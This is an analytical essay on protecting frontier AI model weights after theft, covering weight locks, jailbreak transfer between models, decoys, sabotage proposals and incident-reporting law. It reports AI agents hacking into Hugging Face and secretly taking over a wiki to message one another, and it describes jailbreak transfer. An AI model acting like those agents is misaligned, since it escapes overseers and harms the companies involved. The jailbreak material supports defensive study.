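Dividing the weights themselves is less secure. A large model already runs across several machines, each holding some of its layers, so a thief who breaks into one machine gets only part of the model. But part of a model can still be useful. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which removing a quarter of the layers from a 13-billion-weight Llama model only slightly reduced its performance. A thief with most of the layers might also be able to retrain the missing ones.

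Other designs split the work between a small protected processor and a fast but untrusted AI chip. The protected processor disguises a layer's weights *W* by adding a secret mask *R*, and sends *W* + *R* to the chip. The chip multiplies the layer's input *X* by the disguised weights, and the protected processor then removes the effect of the mask:

*X*(*W* + *R*) − *XR* = *XW*

A completely random mask *R* hides the weights *W* well, but calculating *XR* takes as long as calculating *XW*, so using the chip saves no time. Designers therefore use simpler masking, such as shuffling and rescaling the columns of *W*, and change the secret settings every few rounds.

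Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that several published designs use simple disguises that leave some patterns in the weights intact, and that every change of settings gives an attacker another version to compare. The Royal Navy had a similar problem when it kept changing the tables for Naval Cypher No. 3 but left the codebook in place. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that some systems save time by building all their masks from the same small stock of secret numbers, which weakens them much as reusing pages weakened the KGB's one-time pads.

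Zhou and colleagues could train a close substitute for a protected model using information that the disguise failed to hide. Their largest model had only 1.5 billion weights, and the attack relied on knowing which public model the protected one was derived from. A thief would lack that knowledge if the developer kept its base model secret. Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger disguise, which on average reduced the substitute's accuracy to what an attacker could reach without seeing any weights. They tested it only against their original attack, so an attack designed to defeat the new disguise may still work.

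### Networks locked to a secret or a chip

A developer can also alter the network so that it works properly only with a secret. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of image and video models, describes such model locking as a small field compared with watermarking and other ways of proving ownership.

Li and colleagues designed a lock for language models. It shuffles some of the values passing through one part of the network, and an AI chip with the right key puts them back in order. With a wrong key, the models they tested became unusable. A lock with a 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the computation. An earlier type of lock barely harmed these models with a wrong key, and in some tests on one of these models, an attack recovered the lock's whole key.

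The new lock did better, but the tests were undemanding. Attackers put up to 86% of the shuffled values back in place against the smallest version, and no more than 38% against the largest. The models had only 4 to 8 billion weights, and each attack ran for at most two hours on a workstation. An attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the whole locked section, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and a state that had stolen a frontier model would probably try to.

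Fine-tuning can also break older locks by changing the weights they depend on, which can leave the model working without its key (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*). The owner then has to lock the model again and redistribute it. Wang and colleagues instead remove a small set of important weights and use them as the key. Later updates change only those weights, so the rest of the model stays useless without them. On a test with 100 types of image, the locked model scored 1.02%, about the same as guessing, while models with earlier locks scored up to 87%. A thief who also gets the removed weights has the whole model, and Wang and colleagues tested the method only on fairly small image and text models.

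The developer can lock its next release with a new key, but none of these locks lets it disable a stolen copy whose key the thief already has. If every licensed chip holds the same key, extracting it from one chip unlocks the model for everyone, and the developer may have to replace all the chips. Giving each chip its own key would limit the loss, but the developer would have to prepare a separate version of the weights for every chip.

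*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more extreme design, in which the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip's circuits. Customers would have no file to copy, but the developer and the manufacturer would still have one that could be stolen. The developer also couldn't correct the model without making new chips.

Keeping weights encrypted on attested hardware is the most practical of these designs today. It adds little overhead at a realistic scale, and hardware makers have a working procedure for withdrawing trust from flawed machines. It also works well with splitting the decryption key among custodians. The disguises and locks have not been tested to the same extent on large models or against well-funded attackers.

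### Attacks developed on the stolen copy

The developer probably still offers the stolen model to the public. The thief can try white-box attacks on the copy in private and use only the successful ones on the public version. An attack will work about as often on the public model as on the copy unless the developer has changed the model or added protection around it.

Google faced this situation with Magika, a small network that helps Gmail decide which scanner should check an attachment for malicious software. Google had published the same weights that Gmail was using. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with the public copy could make Magika misidentify a file 90% of the time by changing 13 of its bytes.

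They then tried the attacks on a version of Magika retrained from a different random start. Of the attacks that changed ten bytes, 35% succeeded. When the attacker trained several versions and looked for changes that fooled them all, the success rate rose to nearly that of an attack on the original. Magika is small enough for an attacker to train hundreds of versions. Few thieves could do that with a frontier model, though they could make many fine-tuned variants of the stolen one.

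Researchers usually measure how well attacks transfer between language models by how often a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, also works on another model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) developed jailbreaks with full access to several base models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked significantly better on models fine-tuned from the same base than on models fine-tuned from unrelated ones. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning the stolen model will protect it from attacks developed on the original.

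Fewer attacks seem to carry over between models from different generations. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an automated search to build collections of jailbreaks against four generations of Google's Gemma. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the prompts in a collection produced harmful answers from the model they were built for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% did so on other generations. In the collection built for Gemma 3, 33.7% of prompts worked on that model and 2.4% on Gemma 4, so on average at most about 7% of the successful attacks carried over. The search used the models' answers and not their weights, so white-box attacks might carry over at a different rate. A small language model judged whether answers were harmful, and a larger one agreed with only 74% of its harmful verdicts in a sample.

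*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied 380 pairings of 20 models. It measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, not how often attacks carried over. The prediction was never poor when two models represented ordinary prompts in very similar ways. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, so a different design does not guarantee protection.

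They also found that distilling one model from another's answers to harmless questions made the two more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them. A replacement distilled from the stolen model might therefore learn some of the same weaknesses.

Hardening a model against attack before a theft might help the thief afterwards. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested image-recognition networks of 36 designs and found that attacks developed on hardened networks worked better on other networks than attacks developed on ordinary ones. It is unclear whether this applies to language models. If it does, developers should be especially wary of relying on small changes to a hardened model after a theft.

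### The closest thing to a new key

No change to a deployed model is both as cheap and as effective as changing a cipher key. The table compares three options, using round numbers for a large developer.

| Change | Cost | Time | Likely effect on the thief's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by fine-tuning | About $2,000 of computing, plus staff and testing | Days to weeks | Stops many known attacks, but others may carry over |
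| Add a separate filter | About $20 million a year | Days if ready, otherwise months | Forces the thief to get past a component the thief can't examine |
| Train a new base model | $71 million to $200 million | About six months | Stops most attacks, if the Gemma results apply |

The estimate for a patch assumes 100 million tokens of extra training for a model that was trained on ten trillion tokens at a cost of $200 million. The filter is a second model that checks requests and answers. Its estimate assumes it needs 2% as much computing as the main model, on a service that costs $1 billion a year to run. Neither estimate accounts for ordinary customer requests that the patch or filter blocks by mistake.

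The lower cost figure for a new base model assumes a year of improvement in training methods, at the rate used earlier to price stolen research. RAND estimated that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year. A 5,000 GPU-year run takes three months on 20,000 chips, and the time estimate adds three months for later training and testing.

Training a new base model has the effect most like changing a cipher key, because it replaces the weights the thief has been studying, but it is far too slow and expensive to do after every suspected theft. A filter works most like a key, since it relies on a secret kept outside the stolen file, which the developer can replace without retraining the main model. The filter should not be derived from the stolen model, because it might inherit the same weaknesses, and its weights should be stored on machines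 the intruder could not reach. It also needs replacing from time to time, because the thief can learn about it by sending it requests.

Google also trained a version of Magika on files whose bytes had been scrambled with a secret key, and scrambled each new file the same way before the network read it. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute versions and could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling took less than a microsecond per file, but stronger scrambling made the network much less accurate. Google has installed this version in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues are unsure whether the method would work for harder tasks, and a language model might lose much of its ability if it had to learn from scrambled text. Changing the key also requires retraining the network, which is practical only for a small one.

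Even a low carry-over rate leaves a determined thief with a good chance of finding something that works. Suppose that the thief has 50 attacks and that each has a 5% chance of working on the replacement, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

But the thief can no longer tell in advance which attack will work. To find out, the thief has to try the attacks on the developer's own service, where the developer can notice the failures and close the account. In practice, similar attacks tend to fail together, which lowers the thief's chance of success.

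### Whether the next release is soon enough

Developers replace their leading models every few months anyway, so an emergency replacement may seem unnecessary. The Gemma results partly support this objection, because few harmful attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. If a new base model is nearly finished when the developer discovers the theft, it makes sense to add a filter and release the new model early.

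However, some new releases are built on an old base model. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months but trains a new base only once a year. After a theft on a random day, the next release is on average two months away, but the next base is six months away. The releases in between are fine-tuned from a base that the thief may have, and experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that they will share many of its weaknesses. If the developer treats every release as a change of key, it may leave customers exposed for months longer than it realises.

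A new generation may also be weaker than the one before. In Mitra's tests, Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2, on which 19% of attacks succeeded. The difference appeared in every run, but it is not statistically significant because each model had only three runs. A rushed replacement could therefore fix the weaknesses the thief knows about but introduce new ones that anyone could find.

The developer can test the objection by having its staff develop attacks on the old model and counting how many work on the new one. The method used by Angell and colleagues offers a quick preliminary check. They gave two models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, found the 100 other prompts with the most similar representations in each model. If these sets largely overlap between the old and new models, the developer should expect attacks to carry over.

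The developer also has to retire the old model. Customers often build products around a particular version and ask to keep it, and some will have fine-tuned it. As long as any of these versions remain available, the thief can keep using attacks developed on the stolen copy against them. Launching a replacement but leaving the stolen model running for old customers would repeat Microsoft's mistake of keeping its 2016 signing key valid too long.

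## Limiting what a thief can do with the copy

A replacement model can protect the developer's own service, but the thief's copy still works. RAND called planning for that situation an important part of AI security, but left it outside the scope of its study of model weights. A developer and its government can still make the copy less useful by strengthening whatever the thief is likely to attack, trying to recover the copies, limiting the thief's computing power, or deceiving and sabotaging the thief.

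### Fixing the targets first

In January 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a list of hacking tools it had stolen from the NSA. Fortune (2017) described the group as widely believed to be a front for the Russian government. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. A former NSA employee told The Washington Post that someone with a foothold inside a network could use it to "compromise everything", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*

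The list gave outsiders only code names, but the NSA knew what each tool did. Microsoft cancelled its regular security update in February, and on 14 March it fixed the flaws behind EternalBlue and three similar tools. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) reported that Microsoft had thanked many people for reporting other flaws that month, but nobody for these. Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, inferred from the timing that the NSA had warned Microsoft. A former Pentagon cybersecurity official said the same, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*.

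The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April. On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted its victims' files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, although the fix had been available for 59 days.

Many owners had not installed the update, but others had none available. Tripwire, a security company, reported that Microsoft had written fixes for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported, at around the same time as those for supported versions. Microsoft did not release these fixes to the public until after the outbreak began.

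International Business Times criticised the NSA for not telling the public how dangerous the flaw was. A stronger warning might have persuaded more owners to update, but it would also have helped attackers identify which fix to study. Attackers can compare a program before and after an update to see what changed. Russo considered the flaw effectively public from the day Microsoft fixed it.

An AI developer could prepare likely targets in a similar way after a theft. It could remove the safeguards from its own copy of the stolen model, use it to search widely used software for flaws, and report them to the software's maintainers. The NSA had an easier job because it knew which flaws its tools exploited. The developer has to guess what the thief will find, but it usually has far more computing power than the thief, and software companies can let it search source code that the thief has never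 seen.

Finding the flaws is only part of the work. If the developer finds a share *d* of the flaws the thief could exploit, and owners install the fixes on a share *i* of their machines, then the chance that a given machine is safe from a given flaw is

*d* × *i*

With made-up values of 90% for *d* and 80% for *i*, the chance is 72%. A perfect search would raise it only to 80%, while getting every owner to install the fixes would raise it to 90%. After a theft, the developer might therefore do more good by helping hospitals and small companies install them than by searching for the last few flaws.

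Preparation works best for software, because one fix can protect millions of machines. It is harder to prepare for a thief who wants help with a biological weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for known pathogens, and health services can stockpile medicines, but neither measure is as quick or complete as a software update. Banks can guard against fraud by adding checks to large transfers, though this somewhat inconveniences their customers.

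### Recovering or suppressing copies

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models, the largest with 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan a week later. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Users soon also put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests.

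GitHub removed 403 repositories in response to Meta's notice of 20 March, because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies users had made of one repository infringed the company's rights as much as the original did (GitHub 2023). A notice like this can remove copies from a cooperative website, but BitTorrent has no central host to receive one, and people who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

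In June 2023, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, citing the danger of fraud, malware and harassment (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023). They complained that the full model was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for public download in July, so even if the takedowns had worked, they could have protected Meta's lead for less than five months.

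A takedown notice also needs a legal basis. Meta's notice relied on copyright, but it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, because an automated process produces them. Trade secret law may help against the original thief, but it is weaker once the weights are public.

Recovery is more promising when one criminal group holds the weights and has not yet passed them on. The group has a reason to keep them scarce, because it can sell them or threaten to publish them. Contacting buyers or demanding a ransom also gives the police something to trace.

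Suppose the police can find and seize any one copy with probability *p*. If the copies are independent, the chance of seizing all *n* of them is *pⁿ*. With an 80% chance for each copy, the police have a 51% chance of seizing all three copies from a thief who has three. With 403 copies, they have less than a 2% chance of seizing them all, even if the chance for each is 99%.

Even if a seizure misses a backup, the seized machines may hold records of what the thieves asked the model and who received the weights, which would help investigators assess the damage. But thieves who learn the police are close may publish the weights out of spite or sell them quickly. Paying them to delete their copies would be a poor substitute for a seizure, since nobody can check that they have done so.

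### How much computing power a thief needs

A thief can run a stolen model for a few people on little hardware, but would need a data centre to run it as a large workforce of AI agents. Brown and colleagues' example model, after fourfold compression, fits on one eight-chip server, with about 40% of the memory left for the text it is processing. Developers seldom disclose the size of their leading models, so a current one could need more or less hardware.

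The speed of the server depends on how many of the weights the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of them at a time. Each weight in use requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a rough estimate is

tokens per second = (chips × operations per second × utilisation) ÷ (2 × weights in use)

Suppose each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second but spends only 5% of that capacity on useful calculation, because it is often waiting for data. If the model uses 200 billion weights per token, the eight chips produce

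(8 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.05) ÷ (2 × 2 × 10¹¹) = 2,000 tokens per second

That would run 40 agents at 50 tokens a second each. The table extends the estimate to more agents, assuming each chip rents for $4 an hour.

| Agents working at once | Chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | $768 |
| 4,000 | 800 | $76,800 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | $1.92 million |

At these prices a thousand tokens cost about 0.44 cents, just under RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent. The result could easily be several times too high or too low, but an error of that size would still leave a large difference between 8 chips and 20,000.

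Export controls can do much more about the 20,000 chips than about the eight. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In the best case, the controls force a state that has stolen a model to run fewer copies or divert chips from its own AI projects. They don't affect chips that are already in the country or that its own factories make. Smugglers can also hide eight chips far more easily than thousands.

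*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and require features that report a chip's location. These measures would make smuggling harder, but they would do less to stop a thief who rents chips that are in their authorized locations.

To catch such a thief, cloud companies would have to check who their customers are. These checks would deter some criminals and create records that investigators could use. But a determined group could evade them by using a front company, renting from a provider that doesn't check, or hijacking an honest customer's account, as criminals do in LLMjacking cases.

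Cloud companies could also compare the weights their customers load with a fingerprint that a developer provides of its model. But they would have to inspect their customers' data, which many customers would refuse to allow. Confidential computing, which hides a developer's own model from the cloud company, would also hide a stolen copy equally well.

Denying people computing power may matter most after a public leak. Most people who would download a model out of curiosity or malice cannot afford an eight-chip server. However, someone with enough chips could distil the leaked model into a smaller one that runs on cheap hardware, and share that. The smaller model would probably be less capable, but it might be good enough for fraud.

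### Flawed designs for Soviet collectors

In July 1981 President Mitterrand of France told President Reagan about a spy inside the KGB's programme for stealing Western technology. The spy was Vladimir Vetrov, whom the French had code-named Farewell. He supplied some 4,000 pages of documents, including a list of the technology the KGB still wanted.

In *The Farewell Dossier*, his 1996 account for a CIA journal, Gus Weiss recalls visiting the CIA's director, William Casey, in January 1982 and proposing a use for the list. Weiss, then an economist on the staff of the US National Security Council, suggested letting the KGB obtain the products it was looking for, after American engineers had altered them to pass inspection and fail later. The CIA carried out the plan with the Defense Department and the FBI.

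According to Weiss, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and engineers installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

Weiss thought the plan would succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet officials would then distrust everything they had stolen, including the genuine items. Oleson (2024) reports in *Farewell Dossier* that Soviet scientists did delay or abandon work based on stolen software because they couldn't tell which of it was sound. But Weiss wrote that the Soviet Union never detected the operation. Both men may be partly right if Soviet officials suspected sabotage without learning who was behind it, but neither cites Soviet records that would settle the matter.

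### The disputed pipeline explosion

The best-known story about the operation has the weakest evidence. In a 2004 book, Thomas Reed, a former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote that the CIA had sabotaged control software that the KGB stole from a Canadian company. The software supposedly ran normally for a while, then raised the pressure in a Siberian gas pipeline until the pipeline exploded. Reed called it the largest non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space.

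The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) repeats the story but says the archive had found no government documents about the explosion. Oleson cites the scholar Thomas Rid, who found no press reports from 1982 confirming it. Weiss's own account mentions the turbines but no explosion, which is surprising if his plan had caused one so large.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region, remembered a different event. He says in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that a pipeline near Tobolsk broke in April 1982 because builders hadn't weighted it down in marshy ground or given it a bend to absorb temperature changes. He says the fire spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away, and workers repaired both in a day.

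Pchelintsev had an obvious interest in denying that the CIA had fooled his service, but the dates support him if he and Reed meant the same explosion. Weiss did not propose the operation until January, and Reed said the software was set to run for four or five months before it failed, so it could hardly have caused an explosion in April. A later explosion is possible, and accounts place it as late as October, but Pchelintsev said he knew of no other in the region that year.

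The evidence for the wider operation doesn't depend on the pipeline story, since Weiss took part in the operation and described it years before Reed's book. It is much harder to say how much damage the operation did, because Soviet factories also had plenty of breakdowns that the CIA didn't cause.

### Decoy models

A developer could adapt the Farewell method by leaving a flawed model where an intruder is likely to find it. Unlike the decoy files that set off an alarm, this model would have to work well enough for the thief to use. The developer could fine-tune a copy of a real model to do well on standard tests but make subtle mistakes in, for example, long engineering calculations. Based on the earlier estimate for a patch, the computing might cost only a few thousand dollars, but skilled staff would need a long time to design errors that experts would miss.

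A decoy of a model that is already on sale would be easy to expose, because the thief could send the same questions to the developer's public service and compare the answers. A decoy of an unreleased model is better because the thief has nothing to compare it with. The developer must also plant the decoy before the intruder arrives. In 1982 the CIA could start planting decoys after years of Soviet thefts because it knew the KGB would keep coming back. A thief who already has the real weights may have no reason to return.

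Doubt about a stolen model could be more useful than the flaws in it. Suppose a genuine model would bring the thief a benefit *G*, while relying on a doctored one would cost the thief *D*. The thief should leave the model alone if the probability that it is doctored exceeds

*G* ÷ (*G* + *D*)

Suppose a state wants the model to design a weapon, and would gain 10 from a good design but lose 40 from a hidden error. It should stop using the model once its suspicion that the copy is a decoy reaches 20%. If a criminal wants malicious code and can test each program, reducing the loss from an error to 1, the model is worth using until that suspicion passes 91%. Decoys should therefore deter thieves mainly from work in which errors do serious damage and are slow to appear. A thief who uses the model to find software flaws or write fraudulent emails will soon see whether it is any good.

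A decoy also endangers the developer and bystanders. An employee could mistake it for the real model and deploy it, so a few people have to know which is which, and one of them could be the thief's accomplice. If the thief publishes the decoy, an innocent company may build it into a product. Weiss's colleagues could direct their flawed turbines to Soviet buyers, but a model file can end up anywhere. A developer would be safer planting a mediocre model than one that gives dangerous advice.

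### Proposals for sabotage

A government might also try to stop the thief from using a stolen model by attacking the computers it runs on. The most discussed proposal for sabotaging AI projects is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues modelled loosely on nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten its rivals' survival. It should therefore expect them to disable its project, and knowing this should discourage it from racing ahead. Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

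1. Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centres, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

The escalation ladder in the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal lists stealing model weights as a form of covert sabotage. A defender of the proposal explained, in a comment on a critical article, that theft narrows the gap between two states' abilities. MAIM is therefore mainly a way to stop a rival from building a new model, and its supporters might welcome some thefts as stabilising.

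Sabotaging a stolen copy would be harder than sabotaging a training run. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, which satellites can see, but a thief can run a few dozen agents on one server and keep backups elsewhere. An attack would make more sense if a state were running the model on tens of thousands of chips or using it to develop a successor. Even then, the attack would confirm that the weights were genuine, much as Japan's attempts to destroy the wreck of the submarine I-1 showed the Americans that it was worth searching.

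Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that states may not be able to tell who carried out an AI-assisted attack, because advanced systems could imitate another country's methods. Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to strike back at. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, because a state fears losing its project no matter who sabotages it.

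Sabotage is a good answer to a large project that everyone can identify, but the victim of a theft first has to find out which state has the model. If the victim's government guesses wrong, it will attack a country that did nothing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals' progress is hard to see even in the cases Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) was meant for. A stolen copy on a private server would be even harder to see.

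The danger of escalation is a more serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 US policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a state might judge sabotage too risky. They also doubt sabotage would work for long, since the owner can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create a risk of war with or without their proposal, and they think agreed limits, regular talks and inspections would reduce that risk. They also argue that sabotage is useful even if it only delays a rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection and reveals how determined it is.

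Their case depends on very high stakes. If a rival were about to gain lasting dominance, a government might reasonably risk a confrontation to prevent it. But stealing an existing model usually gives the thief a lead of several months, by the earlier estimates of cover time, and bombing a data centre would be a reckless way to shorten that. A covert operation to corrupt the thief's copy is less provocative, but the thief can restore the weights from a backup.

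Some RAND researchers would rather make countries harder to hurt. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes greater resilience as a way to deter conflict over AI. This approach is more like patching Windows against EternalBlue before WannaCry than attacking whoever stole the exploit.

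### Choosing a measure for each thief

The same measure can be worthwhile against a criminal group but nearly useless against a state. The table gives a judgement for each case, based on the examples and estimates above.

| Measure | State | Criminal group | Public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix likely targets | Useful, but a state can search longer for flaws the developer missed | Very useful, since criminals often attack whatever is unpatched | Very useful, but many attackers will look for the remaining weak targets |
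| Recover copies | Almost hopeless | Possible before the group sells or shares the weights | Slows casual users |
| Deny computing power | Can limit how many copies run at once | Easy to avoid for one server, though customer checks may expose the group | Keeps out most individuals until someone makes a smaller version |
| Deceive or disrupt | Decoys may cause costly doubt, but sabotage risks escalation | Police can seize servers, while decoys may waste the group's time | Users can compare results, and a flawed model may harm innocent people |

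A stolen copy can also pass to a different type of thief. A group with suspected links to Russia released the NSA's tools to the public, and the makers of WannaCry, whom the US government later linked to North Korea, then used them. A developer that plans only for a secretive state could be unprepared if that state, or one of its employees acting dishonestly, passes the weights on.

The developer may not know who has the model in the first weeks, so it should begin by looking for flaws in the thief's likely targets. Those flaws need fixing whoever the thief is, and even if no theft took place. Attempts to recover or sabotage the copy have to wait until investigators have identified a holder. Decoys and chip tracking can help only if somebody set them up before the theft.

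## Whom to tell, and how trust was restored

An owner who has lost a secret can warn the people who rely on it or keep quiet. Those people can't protect themselves until somebody tells them, but silence sometimes protects something valuable. In 1942 the British warned Washington that the Germans were reading an American attaché's reports. They knew this from breaking Enigma, and the warning risked exposing that success. But until they gave it, the attaché's reports kept revealing British plans to Rommel.

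### Reasons for silence

A developer that has just found an intruder has good reasons to say nothing in public for a few days. An announcement would warn the intruder, who might then erase evidence or copy faster. If a government tipped off the developer, the announcement might also expose the government's source. The first concern ends once the developer has shut the intruder out, and the developer can often protect the source by not saying how it learned of the intrusion. The desire to protect the company's reputation lasts much longer, and outsiders can't easily tell that motive from the others.

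In 2026, OpenAI disclosed one incident quickly and another slowly. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the slower case, in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about it weeks earlier.

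The July disclosure prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to review its own security evaluations, and within days it had revealed hacking incidents too, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*. A company can search its own logs for the method used to steal a rival's weights only if the rival describes that method.

Customers need to know whether the intruder could reach their data, credentials or fine-tuned models, and other developers need to know how the intruder got in. Neither group needs the developer's guess about who did it, which is the detail most likely to expose a source. After Colmar, the American army similarly described the truck to the French without mentioning the cipher machine.

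### What the law requires after a theft

The EU and several American states have rules specifically for the weights of leading AI models. The strictest is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which signatories use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table sets out what the code and the laws of California and New York require when someone steals weights.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
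|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious security breach, including unauthorised access to weights or transfer of them | 5 days after the developer becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
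| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as California's | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that it has happened | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), reasonable suspicion of exfiltration is enough to start the reporting deadline. The definition of exfiltration covers "access or transfer", so a developer doesn't have to prove that someone took a complete copy. The first report has to give the dates, the chain of events, the harm and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It must also keep its records for five years, which helps if a tip about the theft arrives late.

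The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web notes.

The American state laws have a much higher threshold. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, and a theft of weights counts only if somebody is killed or hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws cut the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to contact a suitable authority, such as the police. Both apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so neither covers the theft of a capable model trained with less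 computing.

Suppose a developer with customers in Europe and California discovers on 1 March that an intruder has copied its released flagship model. The EU code requires a first report by 6 March, but California doesn't require one then. If someone uses the copy in September to help cause an injury, the developer must report it to California within 15 days of discovering this, but it may never learn that its model was involved.

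*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that model theft should be reportable even if nobody has been harmed, because a government learns little new from reports required only after deaths or injuries. Illinois's SB 315 has this limit too.

Governor Hochul of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, highlights the act's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The shorter deadline makes little difference if a theft doesn't meet the definition.

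### Unreleased models and federal bills

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, an exemption that became controversial after unreleased models from OpenAI attacked a real company (MLex (2026)). A developer might therefore argue that it had no duty to report the theft of an unreleased model. A thief would often prefer such a model to the one on sale, because it is usually more capable.

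OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. The case for mandatory reporting would be weaker for a theft that involved only an unreleased prototype.

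Congress has considered several bills but, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have passed an equivalent federal law. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down certain powerful systems. That ability would work on their own servers but not on a stolen copy.

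The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the frontier-model provisions of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, closely follow the state laws. The draft would also override many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks that overriding state laws makes it harmful on balance as written. If Congress replaced the state laws with one that copied their definition of an incident, the gap for thefts that cause no injuries would become national.

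Laseter, quoted by UVA Darden, warns that badly designed rules for compulsory reporting could discourage companies from volunteering information. Arnold and Llerena worry instead that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most will attract the most scrutiny. They propose a simple notice at first and a full report after the emergency, with protection for confidential details. That seems a reasonable answer to Laseter, since a one-page notice takes little time away from the response and applies to evasive companies as well as candid ones.

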